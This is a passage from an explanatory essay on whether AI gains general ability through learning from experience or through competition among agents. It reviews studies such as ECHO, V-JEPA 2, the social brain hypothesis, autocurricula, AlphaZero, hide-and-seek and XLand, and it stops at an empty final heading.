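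The team trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 tasks, with and without the extra term. One model had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives success rates on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Similar tasks, GRPO | Similar tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
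|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The gains on similar tasks are clear. On TerminalBench-2.0, the main result is a doubling of the success rate, but from a very low base. Each model tried the benchmark's 89 tasks five times, so Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23, and Qwen3-14B went from 23 to 48. The model with expert demonstrations went from 34 to 35, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts fell slightly.

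Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the terminal's output after commands from a stronger model. Adding one term to the GRPO loss reduced Qwen3-14B's prediction loss from 0.24 to 0.07 on similar tasks and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less familiar set. GRPO alone barely changed it. Sutton's complaint therefore holds for ordinary RL in this setting, since the models improved at the tasks without getting much better at predicting what their commands would do. But the remedy required only the extra term, and it worked on models that had started from human text.

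The researchers also switched off the reward and trained their best 8-billion-weight model only to predict terminal output. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on similar tasks and by 10 points on a set of Python tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on another benchmark. These are the best results from each run, and on the Python tasks and the other benchmark the team had to discard attempts with malformed commands. When they set λ to 0.2 in the main method, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour whose output was easy to predict. This collapse supports the argument in *Reward is enough* that prediction alone does not train a system to choose useful actions.

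### LeCun's version: predicting states instead of tokens

ECHO predicts the terminal's output token by token. Yann LeCun thinks this kind of prediction wastes effort on details that don't matter, especially in video, where nobody could predict the movement of every leaf. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers that describes its state, and a predictor P estimates the next state from the current one and an action:

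L = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖

The loss is the distance between the predicted state and the state the encoder computes from the next observation. The encoder can omit the leaves if they don't help. It could also make the loss zero by producing the same numbers for every observation, so developers need an extra method to prevent this.

The system plans by trying many sequences of actions in the predictor and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal state. It carries out the first action in that sequence, observes the result and plans again. It does not need a human to demonstrate the right action for that goal.

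The main robot test of this idea used V-JEPA 2, a model built by LeCun's colleagues at Meta. They pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions with about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported in 2025 that robot arms using the model succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in places the model had not seen. The researchers gave the goals as images.

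This is good evidence that a model can plan with predicted states. It is weaker evidence that systems must learn from their own actions, because the model did not learn by trial and error. It learned from internet video and from recordings of robot arms that people operated remotely. Its training resembles a language model's, with a lot of passive prediction followed by a small amount of data about actions. Vedder also reports that GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks, so training on token prediction does not rule out robot control.

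LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend such models beyond the physical world to tasks such as launching a product in a new market. According to Transformer, the company raised over a billion dollars with no plans to generate revenue, and planning with these models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. V-JEPA 2 predates the company, so its results are evidence for LeCun's approach but not for anything AMI Labs has built. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

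### Starting without human data

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a system competent in many fields, but like Millidge they argue that human text limits how much further it can go. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and it could have found a better theory only through experiments. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

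That limit matters less for broad task automation than for new discoveries. AlphaProof also began with human proofs, and then generated about a thousand times as many itself. It shows that experience can supply most of a system's training data, but not that a system can do without human data.

Sutton would prefer not to start from human knowledge. He told Patel that doing so need not be harmful in principle, but that it has always turned out badly in the history of AI, perhaps because researchers become attached to the approach. Patel replied that a pretrained model gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reinforce. This is a strong reply for work that involves language, where an untrained model would almost never succeed by chance.

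An agent that starts from nothing would have to begin with much easier goals and get feedback more often than once per task. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped to develop. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates how well things will turn out from each state. After every step it computes

δ = r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward for that step. Suppose V is the chance of winning a chess game, and taking a piece raises it from 0.50 to 0.62. There is no reward yet, but δ is 0.12, so the agent can reinforce the move immediately. Sutton thinks the same process could guide someone through ten years of building a company, with each sign of progress rewarding the steps that led to it.

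This shortens the wait for feedback, which would make long tasks easier to learn. However, the agent still has to learn V. A chess program can learn which positions lead to wins by playing millions of games, but nobody can found millions of companies. Unless it can use estimates learned from other experience, the agent would need the kind of background knowledge that people get from books and colleagues.

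Patel also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. Sutton may be right about the biology of learning, but accounting, law and most other office work depend heavily on such copying.

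Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the purest test of the claim that systems must learn from experience. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to discover everything, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's first funding round valued it at $5 billion, and NVIDIA is helping to design its computing infrastructure. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the founders described in October how they train agents in open-ended simulations they call "crucibles".

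None of this shows that the method works. When FutureSearch made its forecasts, Ineffable had not published any results, papers or demonstrations, and the median estimate for when it would first do so was November 2027. FutureSearch gave a 51% chance that the first headline result would be in games or simulated environments. Such a result would be weak evidence about office work, because earlier RL agents mastered many games without progressing to open-ended problems, as Silver and Sutton themselves note.

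### Work that a model cannot practise in parallel

Office work also raises a problem for the two-stage claim. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why AI had improved more slowly at using websites and office software than at coding. Results in both areas are easy to check, since a program can confirm, for example, that an order went through. He suggested that for AI to improve quickly at a task, the task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had similarly written, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that a practice environment should be easy to reset, allow many attempts and provide a reward.

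A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project to practise on, but can't have them all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of work, and other tasks have no obvious replica.

| Task | Checking the result | Repeating the attempt |
|---|---|---|
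| Fixing a bug | Run the tests | Copy the project |
| Ordering from a website | Confirm the order | Build a replica of the site |
| Winning a court case | Wait months for the verdict | Not possible with the same case |
| Building a business | Wait years for profits | Not possible |

GRPO learns only by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a negotiation that happens once. An algorithm with a value function could learn from a single attempt, but it would get very little information from it.

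The two-stage claim can still hold if practice on repeatable tasks transfers to tasks that aren't repeatable. Patel considers that an open question. His evidence against strong transfer is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse when they handle longer texts than they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. He also gives other reasons for the slow progress on websites, including the number of tokens video uses, about a million an hour. He expects progress to speed up once AI can build the replicas itself, so some of the limit comes from present costs.

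### Learning after release

One part of the experience claim applies to most current systems, because their weights stay fixed after release. They keep what they learn on a job only if it goes into notes or a later training run. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far too large for any training to cover in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning one company's habits and one client's preferences, most of which nobody has written down. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading developer's compute goes to serving users, and objects that almost none of this work improves the model.

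Developers who doubt that fixed weights are a problem argue that a model could learn a job without changing its weights if six months of work fitted into its context, the text it can use while it works. Memory is one obstacle. By Patel's figures, Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, whereas its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text. Newer designs need less working memory, but Patel thinks a system that learns for years must compress what it has learned, as people do.

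Updating the weights brings the opposite problem, because new training can erase old knowledge. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 1. Its answer on an old task is w₁ + w₂, which should be 2, so it gets that task right. Its answer on a new task is w₁, which should be 0. Each update on the new task reduces w₁ by 10% and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the model's answer on the old task falls from 2 toward 1.

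| Updates on the new task | New answer (should be 0) | Old answer (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A single update does little harm, but the harm adds up. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of both tasks would find them. Training on the new task alone never finds them, because nothing in the data corrects the old answer. Pretraining largely avoids this problem by mixing subjects, but work arrives one job at a time. Developers can mix in old examples, though this takes extra compute. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. He and Javed also think that no simulator can match the complexity of the world, which conflicts with Ineffable's reliance on simulations.

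Small updates also need a lot of data. The coding tool Cursor does learn from its users, but it learns one thing, which suggested edits people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. A single company's work would provide far less. Patel describes two possible solutions:

- In self-distillation, a model that has a long work session in its context acts as a teacher. Training changes the weights so that the model makes similar predictions without the session in front of it. This needs no verifier and gives a signal at every token, but it can only preserve what the model managed to learn in context.
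- In what Patel calls "dreaming", the model builds a simulation of its work and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, probably beats a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step.

Practice in a learned simulation has worked in at least one narrow scientific setting. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* reports that researchers at Princeton trained a network on experimental data to predict when the plasma in a fusion reactor would become unstable. They used its predictions to score a second model, which learned by RL to prevent the instability. A reactor is far easier to simulate than a law firm, though, and Patel himself calls dreaming much more speculative than self-distillation.

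Many jobs may not need either method. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that stored memories, small sets of add-on weights and occasional retraining can handle the user preferences Patel wants models to learn. Patel answers that notes cannot teach a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing written advice to the next student, who has never played. The comparison understates the skill a pretrained model already has, but it fits work unlike anything in the model's training.

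Patel expects learning on the job to become the main way AI improves by the end of 2027. In his account, pretraining makes a model good enough for RL, and RL makes it good enough to deploy. If he is right, fixing a model's weights after those two stages seriously limits it, but Sutton is wrong that human text is a bad place to start.

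## The argument that competition among agents is needed

People learn much of a job from colleagues, customers and competitors, all of whom are learning too. Supporters of the competition claim think that life among other people produced human intelligence, and that AI will need something similar. They agree with Silver and Sutton that a system should learn from the results of its actions, but they think that a system acting alone in an unchanging world soon runs out of things to learn. Their argument has four steps:

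1. Human general intelligence arose largely from dealing with other people.
2. A fixed task stops teaching once a system has solved it, while rivals that adapt keep raising the difficulty.
3. Few training environments reward general ability more than narrow skill.
4. So a system will develop broad ability only by pursuing goals among other agents that are pursuing theirs.

### Social life and large brains

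In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that human intelligence evolved mainly through the struggle for position within social groups. Anyone who could predict and manipulate the others gained an advantage, so the others benefited from becoming cleverer too. Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this idea Machiavellian intelligence in a 1988 book (Byrne, 2018). Robin Dunbar's related social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains to handle the cooperation, deception and competition of group life.

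*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) compared brain size across 128 primate species, correcting for body size and shared ancestry. Species that moved to more complex social lives evolved larger brains for their body size, and those that moved to a diet of leaves evolved smaller ones. The best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation that remained after accounting for body mass. Body mass alone explains about 80% of the variation in brain size, so these three factors account for only about 6% of the total.

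Comparisons within a species also provide evidence. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, pooled many such studies and found that sociality and cognition tend to go together, though nearly all the studies were of mammals and birds.

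Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish show that a large brain does not require a social life. Most are solitary, many die after breeding once, and some eat each other. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings are more complex. No measure of sociality predicted brain size.

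Even among primates, social and ecological explanations of brain size are hard to separate. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) found that most social and ecological traits vary together closely enough to form a single statistical component. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) add, in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, that brains may have grown for some reason other than group living, and that this growth may then have let animals live in larger groups.

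González-Forero and Gómez-Robles simulate how brains grow and evolve, then check which conditions produce human brain and body sizes. In the best match, people spent 60% of their food-gathering effort on problems they faced alone, 30% on cooperating against the environment and 10% on competition between groups. The model allowed for competition between individuals, which the Machiavellian hypothesis emphasises, but the best match included none. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because individuals could rely on each other's skills. The model makes strong assumptions, such as a constant chance of survival at every age, and the researchers chose the percentages to fit the observed sizes. It therefore shows only that mostly non-social pressures could have produced the human brain.

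Brain size is also a poor substitute for general intelligence, which the argument needs to explain. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel et al., 2013) reports the results of social and nonsocial tests given to 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social test but no better on the nonsocial one. If that pattern is common, social pressure mostly produces social skill.

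The cultural brain hypothesis gives other people a large role, but not as rivals. It holds that brains evolved to acquire and store useful information, whether an animal discovers it or learns it from others. Basava and colleagues describe simulations of this theory in which most conditions favoured learning alone, a small range favoured learning from others, and a very narrow range led to humans' extreme dependence on learning from others. If this theory is right, the main human advantage was copying what others knew, and pretraining on human text is already a form of copying.

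### Why adapting rivals keep a task difficult

The second step of the argument does not depend on how people evolved. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a one-player game on a board of 19 by 19 points. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. If a second player places white stones in turn, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

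The same effect appears in GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed. Once a model succeeds in 99% of its attempts at a fixed task, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts still change its weights, so training almost stops. If the model instead competes against an opponent that improves equally fast, it keeps winning about half the time, and nearly every group still changes its weights.

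When one agent finds a better strategy, its rival's old strategy works less well. The rival has to learn a new one, which changes the problem for the first agent. Leibo and colleagues, then at DeepMind, call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. Neither agent has to seek out new experiences deliberately, because each meets them while trying to do well. Without such rivals, researchers have to build one environment after another by hand, a bottleneck they call the "problem problem".

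Cooperation can also create challenges. Suppose each boat in a fishery gains by catching more, but the fish will run out if every boat does so. The group can solve this with a rule and a penalty for breaking it. But someone then has to enforce the rule, and each member would rather leave that work to the others. The group may then need inspectors, and someone has to check the inspectors. The claim about competition therefore covers any setting where goal-seeking agents adapt to each other, including teams and institutions.

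Agents in an autocurriculum can also keep learning but return to strategies they have already used. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that mostly plays rock teaches its opponent to play paper. The agent learns to answer with scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and the agent moves to paper. Developers reduce this problem by making a system play against many of its earlier versions, so that it does not forget how to beat them.

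Leibo and colleagues asked whether autocurricula would produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answered "Perhaps not." Other animals also compete and cooperate, yet they did not develop science. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people keep old solutions and build on them. This explanation makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that competition achieves much less without accumulated knowledge.

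Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to language models in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They argue that algorithms now absorb data so well that producing new data is becoming the bottleneck. An RL agent can produce its own, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into repeating the same actions and stops learning. A group of agents can keep changing the world for each other. They can also start with no skill, whereas a beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so would get no reward to learn from.

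Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that as players improve at a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the useful strategies shrink to a small set that beat each other in a cycle, so little new happens. They add that existing multi-agent algorithms still fail to achieve what they call compounding innovation, where each new skill makes further skills possible. They suggest combining arms races with competition for resources, lasting relationships, organisation into larger groups, and language, but nobody has shown that this combination works.

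The second step is therefore right about any single task, but developers can replace a task once a model has solved it. They have done so on a large scale. Lambert estimates that a current training run uses about a million RL environments, and Patel expects AI to build more of these itself. The problem problem is partly a matter of cost, which may fall.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Training in many environments might still teach a system only narrow skills. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how many environments would lead a system to general intelligence, and distinguished two hypotheses: the easy-paths hypothesis, that many would, and the hard-paths hypothesis, that such environments are rare and most training leaves a system stuck with specialised skills.

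Ngo compared training to walking downhill across a landscape where height represents loss. A generally intelligent system might sit at the lowest point for a given environment, yet training could still fail to reach it, because each step follows the local slope, which may lead into a nearby valley where a set of narrow tricks does almost as well. So for training to produce general intelligence, the environment must be one where general intelligence does much better than narrow skill and where each small step towards it also reduces loss.

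Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Researchers once expected that playing chess well would require general intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do nothing else. Ngo thought this happened because training always measures performance on particular tasks, so it cannot directly reward ability on tasks outside the training set.

These examples also count against the competition claim. AlphaZero trained entirely against an adapting rival, yet it is one of the clearest cases of narrow skill. Competition in a small world evidently isn't enough, so defenders of the claim must also require a rich world. Ngo imagined a large simulation in which agents earn rewards for a simple task such as gathering virtual food. To gather more, they might learn to communicate, form coalitions or work out the simulation's physics. A little extra training could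 then adapt these general skills to real jobs, much as people need only a few years to learn work that evolution never prepared them for.

### What human evolution can show about training

Many people find easy paths plausible because evolution produced general intelligence without anyone designing the environment. Ngo replied that this inference ignores a selection effect. Suppose that half of all planets with animals eventually produce intelligent life if paths are easy, but only one in a million does if paths are hard. An outsider who picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent life would have evidence favoring easy paths by a factor of 500,000. But people would find themselves on a planet with intelligent life under either hypothesis, because a planet without it would have nobody to observe it.

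Our existence therefore proves that a suitable environment is possible, but doesn't show how common such environments are. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think that existing at all is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which another species has a brain with as many neurons as a human's, but the brain weighs no more than before and uses no energy. The animals' bodies stay the same, only their brains evolve, and people stay away. After about 100 million years, could the species do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws? If easy paths to these abilities are common, many species should develop them.

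Ngo expected that most would not. Some animals are too solitary for communication to matter, and no other social species has even a rudimentary language. Other animals cannot handle complex tools, or would soon exploit their surroundings so well that more intelligence brought no benefit. This answer is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment. The selection effect also applies to some of these cases, because a chimpanzee's prospects depend on many traits it shares with us.

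The thought experiment gives only limited support to the claim that competition is needed. Ngo listed many other conditions that may have helped people, including cooked food, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and the ability to speak. If general intelligence needed several of these at once, adding rivals to a training environment would not be enough.

### How GPT-3 changed the argument

GPT-3 was a difficult case for the hard-paths hypothesis because it could do many things after training on a single task. Rohin Shah, who summarised Ngo's essay for an AI safety newsletter, wrote that hard paths had been a central reason he expected general AI later than many other researchers did. GPT-3 made him think it more likely that designing the environment would not be very hard, and he moved his forecast earlier. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he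 had thought.

Neither of them abandoned the hypothesis. Ngo compared GPT-3 to the chess programs because it did well at its task, arguably without being able to reason. He thought that training on language alone might level off before models learned to reason. Current models do reason at length, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers was central to that change. Ngo was therefore right to doubt that GPT-3's training would be enough, but models learned to reason without a world of competing agents.

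### What a learner can inherit

GPT-3's breadth points to the most serious objection to the competition claim, which is that text already contains much of what social competition produced. Lawyers draft contracts to block the other side's tricks, judges respond to opposing arguments in their judgments, and chess books record generations of moves and replies. A model can learn from these texts without repeating the rivalries behind them, as a law student can learn a statute without living through the dispute that led to it.

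Language is the clearest example. Speaking is of little use until others can understand, and vice versa, which may be one reason evolution took so long to produce language. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that a model trained on human text does not have this problem. Ngo agreed and revised his essay.

Defenders could answer that such a model did learn from competing agents, since people wrote the text. But every language model would then meet the requirement, which makes the claim trivial. The competition claim conflicts with the two-stage claim about how to train AI only if it requires the system itself to train among agents that respond to it.

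Shah raised a further objection to drawing lessons from human evolution. In the simulations behind the cultural brain hypothesis, social learning is favored because large brains are very hard to sustain and lives are short, which makes it easier for many small brains to make discoveries and share them. Suppose a group needs 100 pieces of knowledge, and discovering each takes one unit of brain capacity. One brain with 100 units could discover them all, or 100 brains with two units each could use one unit to make a discovery and the other to learn from the rest of the group.

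| How cost rises with brain size | Cost of one large brain | Cost of 100 small brains |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the size, as in the simulations | 10,000 | 400 |
| In proportion to the size, as Shah assumed for AI | 100 | 200 |

With the first kind of cost, a society costs one twenty-fifth as much as a single large brain. With the second, the single brain costs half as much as the society. An AI system also does not age or die, so it does not need to pass on its knowledge to preserve it. Shah concluded that developers would probably do better to have one system make the discoveries.

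His assumption about cost is too favourable to large models. At a fixed number of training tokens per weight, training compute also rises with the square of the number of weights. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, and each copy has everything the original learned. They can also combine what separate models have learned, as the K2 Team did when it merged the weights of five specialists. People have to teach each other slowly through speech and writing, so AI may not need a society of learners as humans do.

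### Whether an heir can make something new

Supporters of the social path reply that a model can learn what a process has produced without being able to continue that process. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that "assimilation does not imply creation." Their example is the double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves like a wave and later became central to quantum physics. They argue that a model trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted its result.

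In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Current models inherit these concepts from people, who needed centuries of observation and argument to form them.

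Both examples are persuasive evidence of the limits of old text, but they give little reason to think that agents need rivals. The pre-Newtonian model lacks concepts, but a single system that can observe and experiment might be able to form them. Genewein and colleagues themselves suggest forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them against the physical world, which supports the experience claim at least as much as the competition claim. To support competition specifically, one would have to show that scientists needed to argue with each other, and that one system could not get the same benefit by criticising its own ideas.

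AI has also begun to make discoveries. Genewein and colleagues' examples include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. These results did not appear in existing text, so models trained on inherited knowledge can produce new knowledge in at least some fields. A defender of the abstraction barrier can reply that these results use concepts people had already invented, and that mathematics doesn't require physical experiments. The barrier may still apply to inventing concepts, but that limit is much narrower than an inability to create new knowledge.

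### The 2026 case for collectives

Two papers from 2026 revive the social argument with less reliance on rivalry. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from very large numbers of people and AI agents working together, and they want developers to work as hard on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves.

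Evans and his co-authors draw their main evidence from the written reasoning of single models, including DeepSeek-R1. On hard problems, this reasoning often reads like a conversation in which different voices question and correct each other. They call this a "society of thought". Accuracy rose when they prompted and strengthened this style, so it seems to help. The style also became more common when developers trained base models with RL that rewarded only correct answers.

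This is good evidence that debate is a useful way to reason, but it weakens the case for training among other agents. The models developed this debating style while working alone on set tasks, and all the voices come from one set of weights with one reward. They could draw on the many human arguments in their pretraining text. Evans and colleagues come close to stating the inheritance objection when they describe language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active", where the ratchet is the accumulation of human knowledge over generations.

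Genewein and colleagues consider what happens after AI reaches human level. They describe four routes from there to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people:

- larger models with more data and compute
- new kinds of algorithm
- collectives of many agents
- AI that improves AI research

Collectives could divide a problem among specialists and work on its parts at the same time. They could also avoid some of the delays of human organisations, since an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee instead of through layers of managers. But the report does not settle whether a group of near-identical language models would gain much from working together. Today's groups mostly save time by working in parallel, because their members differ little in skill.

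Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who wrote the 2019 paper on autocurricula with two colleagues, also helped write this report. It says that current methods are not enough for human-level AI, but the missing pieces it names are better memory, continued learning and sounder decisions in interactive settings. It lists training among competing agents as one of several ways to produce more data. It treats agent collectives mainly as a way to go beyond human-level AI, not as a requirement for reaching it.

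### Jobs in which the other side adapts

Broad task automation requires only work about as good as a skilled person's. Shah accepted that AI could reach that level by learning from people, and doubted only that it could go further that way. An accountant mostly applies rules that others devised, so a model that has learned those rules does not need to invent new concepts. The abstraction barrier would affect some research jobs, but these are a small part of the economy. There is little evidence that a system must train in competition with other agents to do most work.

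The argument is stronger for jobs in which an opponent is trying to win, such as negotiation, litigation, trading and computer security. A system that copies people also copies habits that an opponent can exploit. Suppose people playing rock-paper-scissors choose rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. A perfect imitator does the same, so an opponent that notices can play paper every time, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%. Playing each option a third of the time would remove the weakness, but imitation alone does not teach this, however much text the model has seen.

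This problem may grow as AI takes over both sides of such work. Genewein and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in computer security to use far more AI as it becomes cheaper. Records of human attackers would then be a poor guide to what a defender will face, and opponents would have time to find the weaknesses of a model with fixed weights. Practice against other learning systems could help, but developers could pretrain the model on text as usual and then add this practice to the RL stage for the jobs that need it. Competition would then be part of training for some jobs, which is much less than the competition claim asserts.

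## What self-play and multi-agent training have produced

If competition gives a system general ability, learning to beat its rivals should also make it better at other tasks. Researchers have looked for this effect in board games, simulated playgrounds and, more recently, language models. Skills have transferred further beyond the game in the language-model experiments, but those experiments started with pretrained models.

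### Winning without transfer

AlphaZero is the purest case of learning from competition. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and random starting weights. For each position, its network produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. A search program uses both to play out possible continuations, and it spends most of its time on the promising ones. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training therefore pulls p towards π, and once the game is over it pulls v towards the actual result z:

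loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · ln p + a penalty on large weights

The middle term of AlphaZero's loss has the same form as a language model's pretraining loss, but its target comes from AlphaZero's own search, which improves as the network does, rather than from text that somebody wrote.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest. It beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), 90 times and lost 8. During training it also discovered on its own the 12 chess openings that people play most often, so in a narrow domain self-play can rediscover knowledge that people took centuries to develop.

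AlphaZero's skill did not transfer beyond the game it was trained on. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as surprising that one architecture could master all three games, but only the method carried over between them. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero could not learn another game without repeating its training from scratch.

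A board game may be too small a world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used a richer one, a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, where one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching objects, but they learned to use them.

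| New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | The start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
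| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

This is the clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum, since each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. An autocurriculum can also stop producing new strategies, and Baker and colleagues think their environment is unlikely to produce a seventh.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" tested whether hide-and-seek training helped agents learn five new tasks that used the same objects and controls. It compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents that had trained alone, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained alone at remembering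 how many boxes had gone behind a wall.

The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, yet they learned this task a little more slowly than agents with no experience and ended up no better at it. This suggests that competition had not made their shelter-building skill general. Baker and colleagues suspect that the experienced agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to separate them.

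### Transfer inside one simulated world

DeepMind next varied the game itself, in an environment called XLand. Each task combines a three-dimensional landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals consist of simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide-and-seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. Some games are fully competitive, some are fully cooperative and many mix the two. By DeepMind's count, the final agents had trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes.

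Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tested these agents on games they had never played. The agents scored in every playable test game, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. This is a low bar, because an agent scores by meeting its goal for a single moment in a two-minute game. Results on a set of games that the researchers designed by hand are a better measure of quality. The table shows average scores as a share of an upper limit that even a perfect player could not quite reach.

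| Agent | Average score on hand-designed games |
|---|---|
| New agent after 30 minutes of training on the game | 9% |
| XLand agent with no training on the game | 39% |
| XLand agent after 30 minutes of training on the game | 77% |

This is real transfer, and much more of it than the hide-and-seek agents showed, but it has clear limits. Every game had the same physics, controls and small vocabulary of goals. The agents could build one ramp but not the several they needed to climb a series of floors. They walked into chasms with no way out because no training landscape had contained one. They also couldn't lead another player to a particular spot until they had practised that game.

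It's doubtful that rivalry produced the transfer. The other players in training did nothing, moved at random, or were the best agents from earlier generations. They did not learn during a generation, so an agent faced new rivals only when one of the five generations ended. The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. A program discarded proposed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent's current skill, and without this filter, the later agents' scores on their weakest tasks fell by about 65%. Stooke and colleagues also tested the method without several of its other parts, but never without the other players, so their results don't show how well an agent would have done training alone on the same variety of tasks.

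### A game played in English

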